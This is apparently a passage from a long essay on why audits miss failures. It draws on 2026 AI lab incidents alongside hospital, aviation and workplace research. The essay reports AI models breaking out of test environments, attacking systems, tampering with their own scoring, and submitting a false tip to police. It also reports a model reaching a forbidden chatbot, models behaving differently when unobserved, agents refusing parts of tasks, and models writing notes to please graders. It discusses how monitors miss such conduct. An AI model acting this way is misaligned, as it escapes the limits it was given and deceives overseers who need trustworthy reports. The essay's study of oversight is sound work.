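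The incidents happened only because both failures occurred. A sealed environment would have kept all of these models away from real systems, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found the connection. Sealing the environment doesn't make a model more careful. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

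Flawed training environments may link the organisation's failures to its models' behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

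The experiment is good evidence that enough flawed training environments can make a model dangerous, so companies have a strong reason to vet them properly. But it concentrated the flaws far more than ordinary training would. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents, but it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

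CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police had not known about it until then. The spam filter prevented the worst harm, but if a detective had received the tip, Anthropic's warning would have come far too late to stop them wasting time on it.

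The model was at fault for submitting false information, but Anthropic had let it practise on live pages where a form could reach a real police force. The company then took almost twelve weeks to find and report the submission. The wider transcript search doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because Anthropic reported only that it found no others as severe as the four break-ins. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder could be less severe than those.

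### Errors and checks without an owner

Anthropic disclosed further process failures in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 that were meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. According to Webull's summary, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. In another case, AI agents refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

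In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, because the company overlooked the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Mowshowitz slightly overstates the case by saying that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, when that was the number of runs in which Anthropic thought access was possible. The objection still stands, because the company had transcripts of the break-ins and did not notice them. Mowshowitz also thinks better of Anthropic for publishing the report, because he expected mistakes at least as bad but did not expect the company to disclose them.

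The public record shows errors, and checks that apparently nobody was responsible for, but it does not show staff knowingly cutting corners. Misconfigurations caused the scoring code to expose reasoning, and Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection. The reviewers who dismissed correct warnings came closest to taking a shortcut, but Anthropic says they approved faulty environments because they mistook real problems for false alarms.

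Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. A technical error leaves traces in code that a later scan can find, as happened at OpenAI, but if an engineer approved an environment without reading it, the only trace might be an ordinary approval. The record therefore gives no reason to accuse anyone at these companies of taking a hidden shortcut, but it is weak evidence that nobody did.

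### What METR could check

Outside reviewers might find failures that a company overlooks or would rather not report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

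They were much less satisfied with the argument for it, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

The review was relatively brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but not independently check whether staff had done the work it described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says Anthropic's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

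In September, METR signed an agreement that gave it more access to investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. It would have access to transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. This access could help establish who was supposed to check the internet connection.

METR received extensive private data for a separate question, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which works only if the company can tell when a model crosses it.

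The public can't fully check METR's judgement either. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

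## Why audits miss what happened

A process audit examines how people did the work rather than whether the result looks right. It can still miss a failure if the sample doesn't include it, the inspector doesn't recognise it, the record doesn't match what people did, or people work differently while someone is watching. Checking more records makes the sample more likely to include the failure, but does little about the other three problems.

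### How many records to check

Suppose that a share f of an organisation's records contain a process failure, and that an inspector who looks at one of these records recognises the failure with probability q. A record drawn at random then produces a finding with probability f × q and no finding with probability 1 − fq. If the auditor draws n records independently, the chance that all of them come up clean is (1 − fq)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

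1 − (1 − fq)^n

| Failure rate (f) | Chance of recognising a failure (q) | Records checked (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 100 | 99.98% |
| 8% | 25% | 100 | 87% |
| 8% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 30,000 | 95% |

The first three rows use roughly the rate of Anthropic's larger scoring error, which Redwood Research thought 100 random samples would probably reveal. The formula supports that estimate if the inspector knew what to look for. Otherwise, q would be zero and no number of samples would have revealed the error. The last two rows match Anthropic's smaller error. Even a perfect inspector would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

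The formula assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of recognising the error in each record, which often overstates the chance of detection. Suppose that q is 25 per cent because only one inspector in four has heard of the rule. A single inspector who checks 100 records then has about a 25 per cent chance of finding an error that occurs in 8 per cent of records, instead of 87 per cent, because someone who doesn't know the rule will miss every violation of it. In that case, adding a second inspector with different training improves the chance of detection more than checking another 100 records.

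An audit that finds nothing is also easy to misread. After 100 clean records, an auditor can be fairly confident that fq, the share of records in which the inspector would recognise a failure, is below about 3 per cent. The failure rate itself is below 3 per cent only if the inspector recognises every failure. If the inspector recognises one in four, the true rate could be nearly 12 per cent. An audit that does find failures will understate them too. If 100 records contained eight failures, the same inspector would report two on average.

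### Failures that cluster

Anthropic's 8 per cent error was confined to three kinds of task. An auditor who checked only programming tasks would have missed it, no matter how many they read.

A hypothetical company trains a model on ten equally common kinds of task. A fault affects 80 per cent of the attempts at one kind and none of the others, so it affects 8 per cent of attempts overall. An inspector who recognises every failure checks 100 attempts.

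| How the auditor chooses the 100 attempts | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| At random from all the work | 99.98% |
| 20 from each of five kinds of task, chosen at random | 50% |
| All from one kind of task, chosen at random | 10% |
| All from the nine unaffected kinds | 0 |

Clustering can mislead auditors who pick a few departments, weeks or types of case and examine those closely. In the appeals office, an auditor who takes every file from a quiet week in January learns little about what the clerk does when forty summaries are due by noon. A random sample of all the work avoids this problem but is often harder to take.

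Random sampling requires a complete list of what is being sampled, which an organisation may not have. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January incident for this reason. Redwood points out a similar difficulty with checking scoring code before any model has trained on it, since the company may not yet have a representative sample of its training tasks. It also suggests focusing some audits on the parts of training that most influence the model, such as the end. This departure from random sampling would be sensible, but auditors couldn't treat the failure rate they find as typical of the whole run.

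### Failures that inspectors don't recognise

Inspectors mostly find the kinds of failure they already have in mind. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release tests gave it no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the 2026 break-ins. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no intended solution within the exercise's limits. Running the existing tests ten times as often would probably not have filled that gap. The company has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

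Sometimes a mechanical test can replace the inspector's judgement. Redwood proposes one for scoring code that is supposed to ignore a model's reasoning:

1. Take a random sample of the model's attempts at its training tasks.
2. Change the reasoning in each attempt and leave everything else alone.
3. Score both versions.
4. If the scores differ by more than the scorer's normal variation, the scorer can probably see the reasoning.

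A computer can do this for thousands of attempts, so it helps with rare errors as well as unrecognised ones. But someone must still decide to test for hidden reasoning, and a scorer that can see the reasoning but rarely reacts to it might pass the test.

An inspector can also see a failure and accept an explanation for it, as some of Anthropic's new monitors would have done with the Mythos 5 break-in. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

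The model's interpretation of the evidence also changed with the context. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had received from the systems it was attacking, one at a time and without the earlier events. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Human auditors may have the same weakness. If so, they would do better to look at what happened before reading the explanation. But the experiment involved only one model and one incident, and removing the context also removes facts that an auditor may need.

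### When auditors check the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to inspect everything, so they check that a policy exists, managers review exceptions and the right people have signed. Organisations learn what auditors ask for and arrange their work to produce it, so an audit can fully meet its own standards and still reveal very little about what people do.

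In the appeals office, an auditor might read the procedure that requires a comparison, confirm that every clerk has attended the training, and find a tick on each of fifty summaries. The auditor could then report that the control was working even if nobody had opened a case file.

Auditing controls still makes sense, because repeating the clerk's comparison takes twenty-five minutes per summary and a sound control protects every claimant, including those outside the sample. The approach fails when the auditor accepts evidence that the control exists as evidence that it works. Opening even a few case files would test whether it works.

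Power's argument explains how this happens, but not how often. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to criticisms of the book by pointing to a later model of the audit trail, which treats record-keeping as something that helps to shape an organisation. Kroll and colleagues draw on Power to criticise documents about AI models, and they also call audits of models unvalidated. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that such audits are useless.

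People sometimes falsify the paperwork. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that staff had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants during the 1980s and 1990s, including records of cracks in reactor parts. Staff also secretly pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel at its Fukushima Daiichi plant during official leak tests in 1991 and 1992, so that the vessel would appear to leak less. The case began in 2000, when Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected equipment at the plant for General Electric, tipped off the government.

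An auditor could have read all of TEPCO's false records without finding the cracks. Watching the leak test would have helped little unless the auditor knew to look for the extra air supply. In the formula, f was high and n could have been any size, but q was close to zero for anyone who relied on the documents. Sugaoka could expose the falsification because he had seen the equipment.

### Rewarding what the audit can measure

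An audit can distort work even when workers falsify nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show mathematically how paying people for the tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from the tasks it can't.

A simplified version of their model has a clerk who spends t₁ hours producing summaries and t₂ hours comparing them with the files. The employer pays a bonus of a for each hour's worth of summaries and b for each hour's worth of comparisons. The personal cost of working, C, depends only on the total number of hours. The clerk chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

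a × t₁ + b × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour of either task is equally hard for the clerk, so the clerk spends every hour on the task with the larger bonus. If the employer can count summaries but can't measure careful comparison, the bonus for comparing, b, is zero. Any bonus for summaries, however small, then leads the clerk to spend no time comparing.

With a fixed wage, the clerk has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide their time as the employer asks. The model assumes that people will do some work willingly. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the employer can count summaries perfectly. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another that competes with it for the worker's attention.

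Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't measure. In a footnote, they mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Piece rates in factories raise the same problem, because workers paid by output may neglect quality or the care of their machines.

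The prediction that checking drops to zero is too extreme for most offices. A clerk who hates wrongful refusals will do some comparisons without a bonus, and a colleague's good opinion can matter as much as money. But some drop is plausible, and it fits what happened at the Texas City refinery, where fewer planned safety actions were completed after managers took them out of the bonus formula.

If a manager's pay or reputation depends on an audit that counts ticks, the manager has reason to make sure every box is ticked, and less reason to spend clerks' time on comparisons. Adding more boxes to the form could make this worse.

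Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest making each task one person's responsibility and putting easily measured tasks in separate jobs from hard-to-measure ones. The appeals office could have one clerk produce summaries to a target and pay another a fixed wage to compare them with the files. The second clerk might still skim out of boredom, but would not have to choose between checking a summary and meeting the target.

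### How people behave when watched

An auditor who distrusts the paperwork can watch the work directly. Some of the best evidence on how far this helps comes from hospitals, which have measured how often staff clean their hands when they know someone is watching and when they don't. Researchers call the change in behaviour when people know they are being watched the Hawthorne effect.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a hospital in Taiwan over 15 months. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses. The 93 secret observers were mostly medical students on placement, who memorised short codes for two or three observations at a time and wrote them down afterwards. Both groups had nearly the same training and passed the same tests.

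The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and location. Staff cleaned their hands on 78 per cent of the required occasions when observers watched openly, and on 55 per cent when observers watched secretly.

| Hospital | With a known observer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, whole hospital | 78% | 55%, by secret observers |
| Brazil, intensive care | 65% by the observer, 71% by sensors | 40%, by sensors |
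| Germany, intensive care | 70% | About 53%, estimated from dispenser use |

Open observation in Taiwan also gave the wrong idea of who needed help. Nurses scored 84 per cent and physicians 68 when observed openly, but 54 and 57 when observed secretly. A hospital that relied on the open figures would have aimed its campaign at physicians and left out nurses. Outpatient clinics scored 65 per cent under open observation but only 24 per cent under secret observation.

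The figures from secret observation are imperfect because the students could misremember, earned about 30 cents for each observation they reported, and watched during their ordinary rounds. Physicians may also have behaved a little better in front of students they were teaching, even though they didn't know the students were keeping count.

The Brazilian study, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, makes it less likely that the gap comes from the way observers count. While a human observer was present, the observer recorded 64.7 per cent compliance and an electronic system recorded a fairly similar 70.6 per cent. Without a human observer, the system recorded 40.3 per cent over more than 26,000 occasions. However, it ran around the clock, so some of the difference could come from nights and busy periods.

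A German study shows most clearly how quickly the effect of being watched fades. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used Wi-Fi hand sanitiser dispensers that recorded every use in an intensive care unit, while a trained student openly watched staff on ten mornings. Dispenser use rose when the student started watching and fell back to its normal level immediately afterwards. The staff evidently knew what to do, so more training would probably not have closed the gap between watched and unwatched use.

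The paper's estimate of 53 per cent may be too high. Rahe and colleagues reduce the observed 70 per cent by about 24 per cent to allow for the student's presence. But staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour on observation days and 2.6 times on other days, a drop of a third. Applying that drop gives about 47 per cent. Both estimates are rough, because a dispenser records each use but not whether it came at the right moment.

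Who does the observing also seems to matter. Over the years, a well-known hygiene specialist had measured between 80 and 85 per cent in the same unit, while the student measured 70. Likewise, an office might get its best but least informative audit results when a senior manager does the audit.

American infection-control guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advises against using open observation to measure routine hand cleaning, but still recommends it for correcting mistakes on the spot, for example while staff insert a catheter into a large vein. It warns that secret observation becomes unreliable once staff spot the observer. These figures are specific to hand cleaning, and a clerk's rate of checking may not change by the same amount.

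AI models may also respond to being watched. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outsider would see its answers. Redwood worries that training on tests for misbehaviour could teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. An auditor who examines only how a model behaves in obvious tests may therefore make the same mistake as a hospital that relies on open observation.

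### Records written by AI

A detailed review note used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had done the review, because inventing a convincing one took much of the effort of doing the work. The clerk had to open page 43 to write "page 43 gives the walking distance as 20 metres, summary corrected". A language model with access to the file and the draft can write a note like that for every summary in seconds, with varied wording and a believable number of corrections. An auditor who judges the clerks by their notes may therefore give the highest rating to a clerk who did very little checking.

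Some of the notes might be accurate. If the model did compare the two documents, the claimant has had some protection. But a record that a clerk had made the comparison would still be false.

Audits can also miss what happened when AI agents do the work. An agent might report that it ran forty tests and all of them passed, and give sensible reasons for choosing them, but the report is only as reliable as the agent. If separate software logged every command, an auditor could check whether the tests ran and what the results were. This would usually be quicker than questioning a human worker about what they did last month.

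So far, these logs have been useful. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' reasoning, because current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. In one case that Rein links to, an agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to use. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

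That advantage lasts only while the agent can't tamper with the evidence. Rein recommends treating everything an AI system writes, including its reasoning, as untrusted. Rein also recommends protecting the software that records and displays this output as carefully as any other critical security system. In an office, this would mean keeping the log of opened files where neither the clerk nor the drafting tool can edit it.

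Logs can also fail without anybody tampering with them. The Next Web explains why Anthropic took almost a year to notice that its filters against biological weapons were not protecting conversations with contractors. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the logging as well as the blocking for about 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people. Reviewers received no warnings from those conversations, which is also what they would have seen if no contractor had done anything wrong. To find a dangerous exchange later, someone would have had to search the raw transcripts.

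An auditor can guard against this by checking that a log records something when it should. If a filter normally flags one conversation in 10,000 and reports none in 133 million, the likeliest explanation is that it isn't running or isn't reporting. (The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but any filter of this kind produces some false alarms.)

### What AI companies let auditors see

Outside auditors face all these obstacles, and they also depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. When a company does share private information, it usually does so under a special contract whose terms are rarely public. The company can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

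A company's control over an audit's scope, timing or publication can weaken the audit. If the company controls the scope, it can leave out the tasks where failures cluster, even if it doesn't know about those failures. If it controls the timing, staff can prepare, much as nurses clean their hands more often when an observer arrives. If it controls publication, outsiders may hear mostly about the audits that went well.

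The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge particular systems. At higher levels, they see more private information, make fewer assumptions and look more widely at how the company makes decisions. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out deception by the company about something important.

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. By their standard, even a cooperative AI company can't currently buy an audit that would rule out serious deception.

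The paper also warns that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It calls for every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Several of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to gain from more audits. That makes their account of auditing's present limits more persuasive, because it goes against their interest.

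Evaluators' access did widen during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get the same kind of access to Anthropic's internal systems as its employees. For their review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from a document that Anthropic wrote.

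An auditor can get more access without the public getting more evidence. In the spring report, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's November report on AI research much more heavily. This does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive in general, because the November report had a different subject and was more commercially sensitive.

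METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers of the November report therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, which is better than being unaware that evidence is missing.

Even an auditor with an employee's access sees much of the work through the company's records. If an engineer approved a training environment without reading it, the auditor will find the same record of approval as for an environment that was read carefully. Interviews may help, particularly if staff can speak without their managers present. Otherwise the auditor has to examine the environment directly, which is possible for only a small share of what the company builds.

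## Ways of making the work visible

Managers can test whether reviewers check work carefully before approving it by adding known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Organisations have also tried automatic tests, blame-free reporting, disclosure rules, monitoring, outside assessors and legal protection for staff. Some of these measures reveal a great deal, but others mainly lead people to hide things better.

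### Planting errors

Suppose the appeals office plants 40 errors in a month's summaries without telling the reviewers where they are. The reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60 per cent, and also catch 30 real errors. If they spot real errors at the same rate, the total number of real errors is

30 × 40 / 24 = 50

so they missed 20. The estimate is rough. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily lie anywhere between about 45 and 74 per cent, which would mean between 11 and 37 missed errors.

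A bigger problem is that errors invented for a test may be easier to spot than real ones. In every row of this table, the reviewers catch 24 planted errors and 30 real ones, so the manager sees the same figures.

| How hard real errors are to spot | Share of real errors caught | Real errors in total | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than planted ones | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| Equally hard | 60% | 50 | 20 |
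| Harder | 40% | 75 | 45 |
| Much harder | 20% | 150 | 120 |

Changing "20 metres" to "200 metres" tests whether a clerk compares figures, but not whether the clerk would notice that a doctor's letter is missing. The office could plant copies of errors that earlier reviewers missed. Even this sample would be unrepresentative, because it would include only errors that somebody eventually found.

For more than twenty years, airports have used software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the fake. Supervisors can use the results to compare screeners or working conditions. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used these records to show that screeners' accuracy fell as a shift went on if bags were arriving quickly.

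The X-ray images test only how well someone reads the screen. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt an alarm went off, but the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back, a failure that the images could not have exposed.

Planting errors in ordinary work gives a more realistic result than an announced test, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In a study of breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

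This also means that planting too many errors makes reviewers unusually alert, so the estimate overstates how well they normally check. A manager who wants better checking may welcome the extra alertness. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent error rate, a worker lost an expected 5 minutes by skipping a check, while doing it took 10. Suppose the manager plants errors in another 2 per cent of items, and anyone who misses one must do 300 minutes of retraining. That adds 0.02 × 300 = 6 minutes to the expected loss from skipping, bringing it to 11 minutes, so the 10-minute check is worthwhile again.

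Penalties also give staff a reason to warn one another about planted errors, much as word of the ICML conference's hidden-text trap spread among reviewers. And the office would have to remove every planted error before the adjudicator saw the summary, or a claimant could lose their benefits because of a test.

### Testing what a scoring program reacts to

Some checks need no human reviewer. For example, Redwood Research suggests a test that changes only a model's chain of thought and compares the scores. It also suggests reading 100 random samples by hand, which finds different faults.

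The automatic test is much better than reading transcripts at finding small effects. Suppose a grader marks out of 10, its marks vary randomly by about one point, and seeing the reasoning lowers them by a tenth of a point on average. Nobody would notice this by reading transcripts, but scoring about 1,600 attempts in both versions would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

A person reading the grader's input can see that it includes the reasoning, even if the reasoning didn't affect the score. They may also notice faults that nobody thought to test for, such as an impossible task. A developer would do well to use both methods, since 100 samples take only a few hours to read.

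The automatic test can also wrongly indicate that a grader cannot see the reasoning. If the tester swaps one harmless paragraph of reasoning for another, a grader that penalises admissions of cheating will give both versions the same score. The changed version should therefore sometimes include such an admission. The tester should also run the test on a grader known to see the reasoning, to confirm that the test detects this.

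The appeals office could test its drafting tool the same way. If the tool must ignore a claimant's nationality, the office could run each file through it twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the summaries. This would reveal a faulty tool, but not whether the clerk had opened the file.

Testing a safeguard before anyone relies on it is better still. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify, before every cybersecurity evaluation, that the test environment is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

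### Reporting without blame

Staff often know about failures that no test would find. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew did not know about the incident.

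The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded by setting up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew tell the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove their names before sharing the lessons.

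The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under these conditions:

- The person sent NASA a report within ten days.
- The violation was unintentional.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
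- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

The second condition excludes hidden shortcuts, which are deliberate by definition. A pilot can get the waiver for misreading an altitude but not for knowingly skipping a checklist. An office that copied these rules would protect a clerk who opened the wrong file but not one who skimmed. The office could also forgive any skipped comparison that a clerk reports promptly, perhaps only once per clerk, so that nobody could keep skimming and avoid punishment by reporting it each time.

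The number of ASRS reports depends partly on people's willingness to report, so it can't be treated as an accident rate. Suppose 1,000 unsafe events happen one year and staff report a tenth of them, or 100. The next year there are only 800 events, but staff trust the scheme more and report a fifth of them, or 160. Reports have risen by 60 per cent even though unsafe events have fallen by 20 per cent. A manager who set a target of fewer reports would be rewarding staff for not reporting.

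It is also hard to measure how much the scheme has improved safety. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. The best evidence is that airlines have copied the idea. Another FAA programme protects staff who report to a committee of representatives from their employer, their union and the FAA, and 262 operators took part as of March 2025.

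Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI, with anonymous reports and no punishment. Some existing schemes cover part of this. The public AI Incident Database collects cases, mostly from the news, and the European Commission has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a scheme that lets any OpenAI employee flag an incident for possible disclosure. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leaders.

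OpenAI's deadlines are useful, since the earliest of the six incidents it disclosed in September 2026 had happened in October 2025. But the scheme mainly covers misbehaviour by models. It includes no promise of leniency for an engineer who admits approving a training environment without reading it, and the report would go to the engineer's employer.

### Disclosure rules and monitoring

A simpler remedy is to make people say when they have used AI. Many scientific journals have tried this. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70 per cent of the journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure, yet signs of AI writing grew about as fast at those journals as at the others. He and Bu also examined roughly 75,000 recent papers in full and found that 76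 disclosed AI use.

Many of the other authors may not have used AI, or may have used it only to polish their English, which some journals allow without disclosure. But 76 is about one paper in a thousand, far too few to be a believable count of AI use. Authors seem mostly to have ignored the rules, which did not obviously make AI use more hidden.

Banning AI may reduce its use briefly. In late 2023, the American Association for Cancer Research barred its journals' reviewers from using language models. Naddaf (2025), in *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, reports that the share of reviews flagged by a detector then fell by half, but more than doubled within months. The initial drop doesn't show whether reviewers stopped using AI or just disguised it better.

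A rule could require staff to record what they checked rather than whether they used AI. Every summary in the appeals office would be marked "AI used", so that label wouldn't help the adjudicator decide where to look. If a clerk instead wrote "medical evidence compared with the file, work history not checked", the adjudicator would know to look at the work history. Clerks will write such notes honestly only if they can safely admit that they didn't check a section.

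Employers can also monitor staff electronically. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no sign that monitoring improved performance on average, and monitored workers were slightly more stressed. In an experiment in *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues, 2023), people who knew they were being monitored cheated more than people who thought they were not. Thiel and colleagues suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct.

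*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes a huge mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line. Researchers who joined the lines as ordinary workers learned that their colleagues had worked out faster methods, but switched back to the official ones whenever a manager came near. When Bernstein put curtains round some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. The workers' shortcuts were mostly improvements, and watching the workers had kept managers from learning about them.

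None of these studies tested AI use in offices, and a log of opened files is less intrusive than a manager watching people work. Still, managers would probably learn more by using the log to ask why a whole team had stopped opening files than by using it to catch individual clerks.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague authorised to investigate.

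Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell their directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who discovers that nobody read the transcripts of a routine test might struggle to show a danger on that scale. Reporting a breach of the act could be easier, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework that someone will read the transcripts, skipping them may break the law, but this also gives developers a reason to promise less.

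SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who vets training environments would have to rely on other laws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for them to promote a "healthy risk culture". In such a culture, for example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, know how to raise concerns and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable doing so. The company also reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. EU whistleblower law separately protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

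These examples address workers' fear of speaking up more directly than a training course would. But a company could run the surveys and ignore the results, as BP's managers largely did at Texas City.

Legal frameworks may also not cover the stage at which things go wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles risks under both the Californian and EU rules, covers models the company has released but only some risks from models it uses internally. OpenAI's best-known failure of 2026, the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, happened while the company was testing models.

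### New controls at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies tightened their controls during 2026. Anthropic's monitoring had already revealed in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to try to please its graders. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version.

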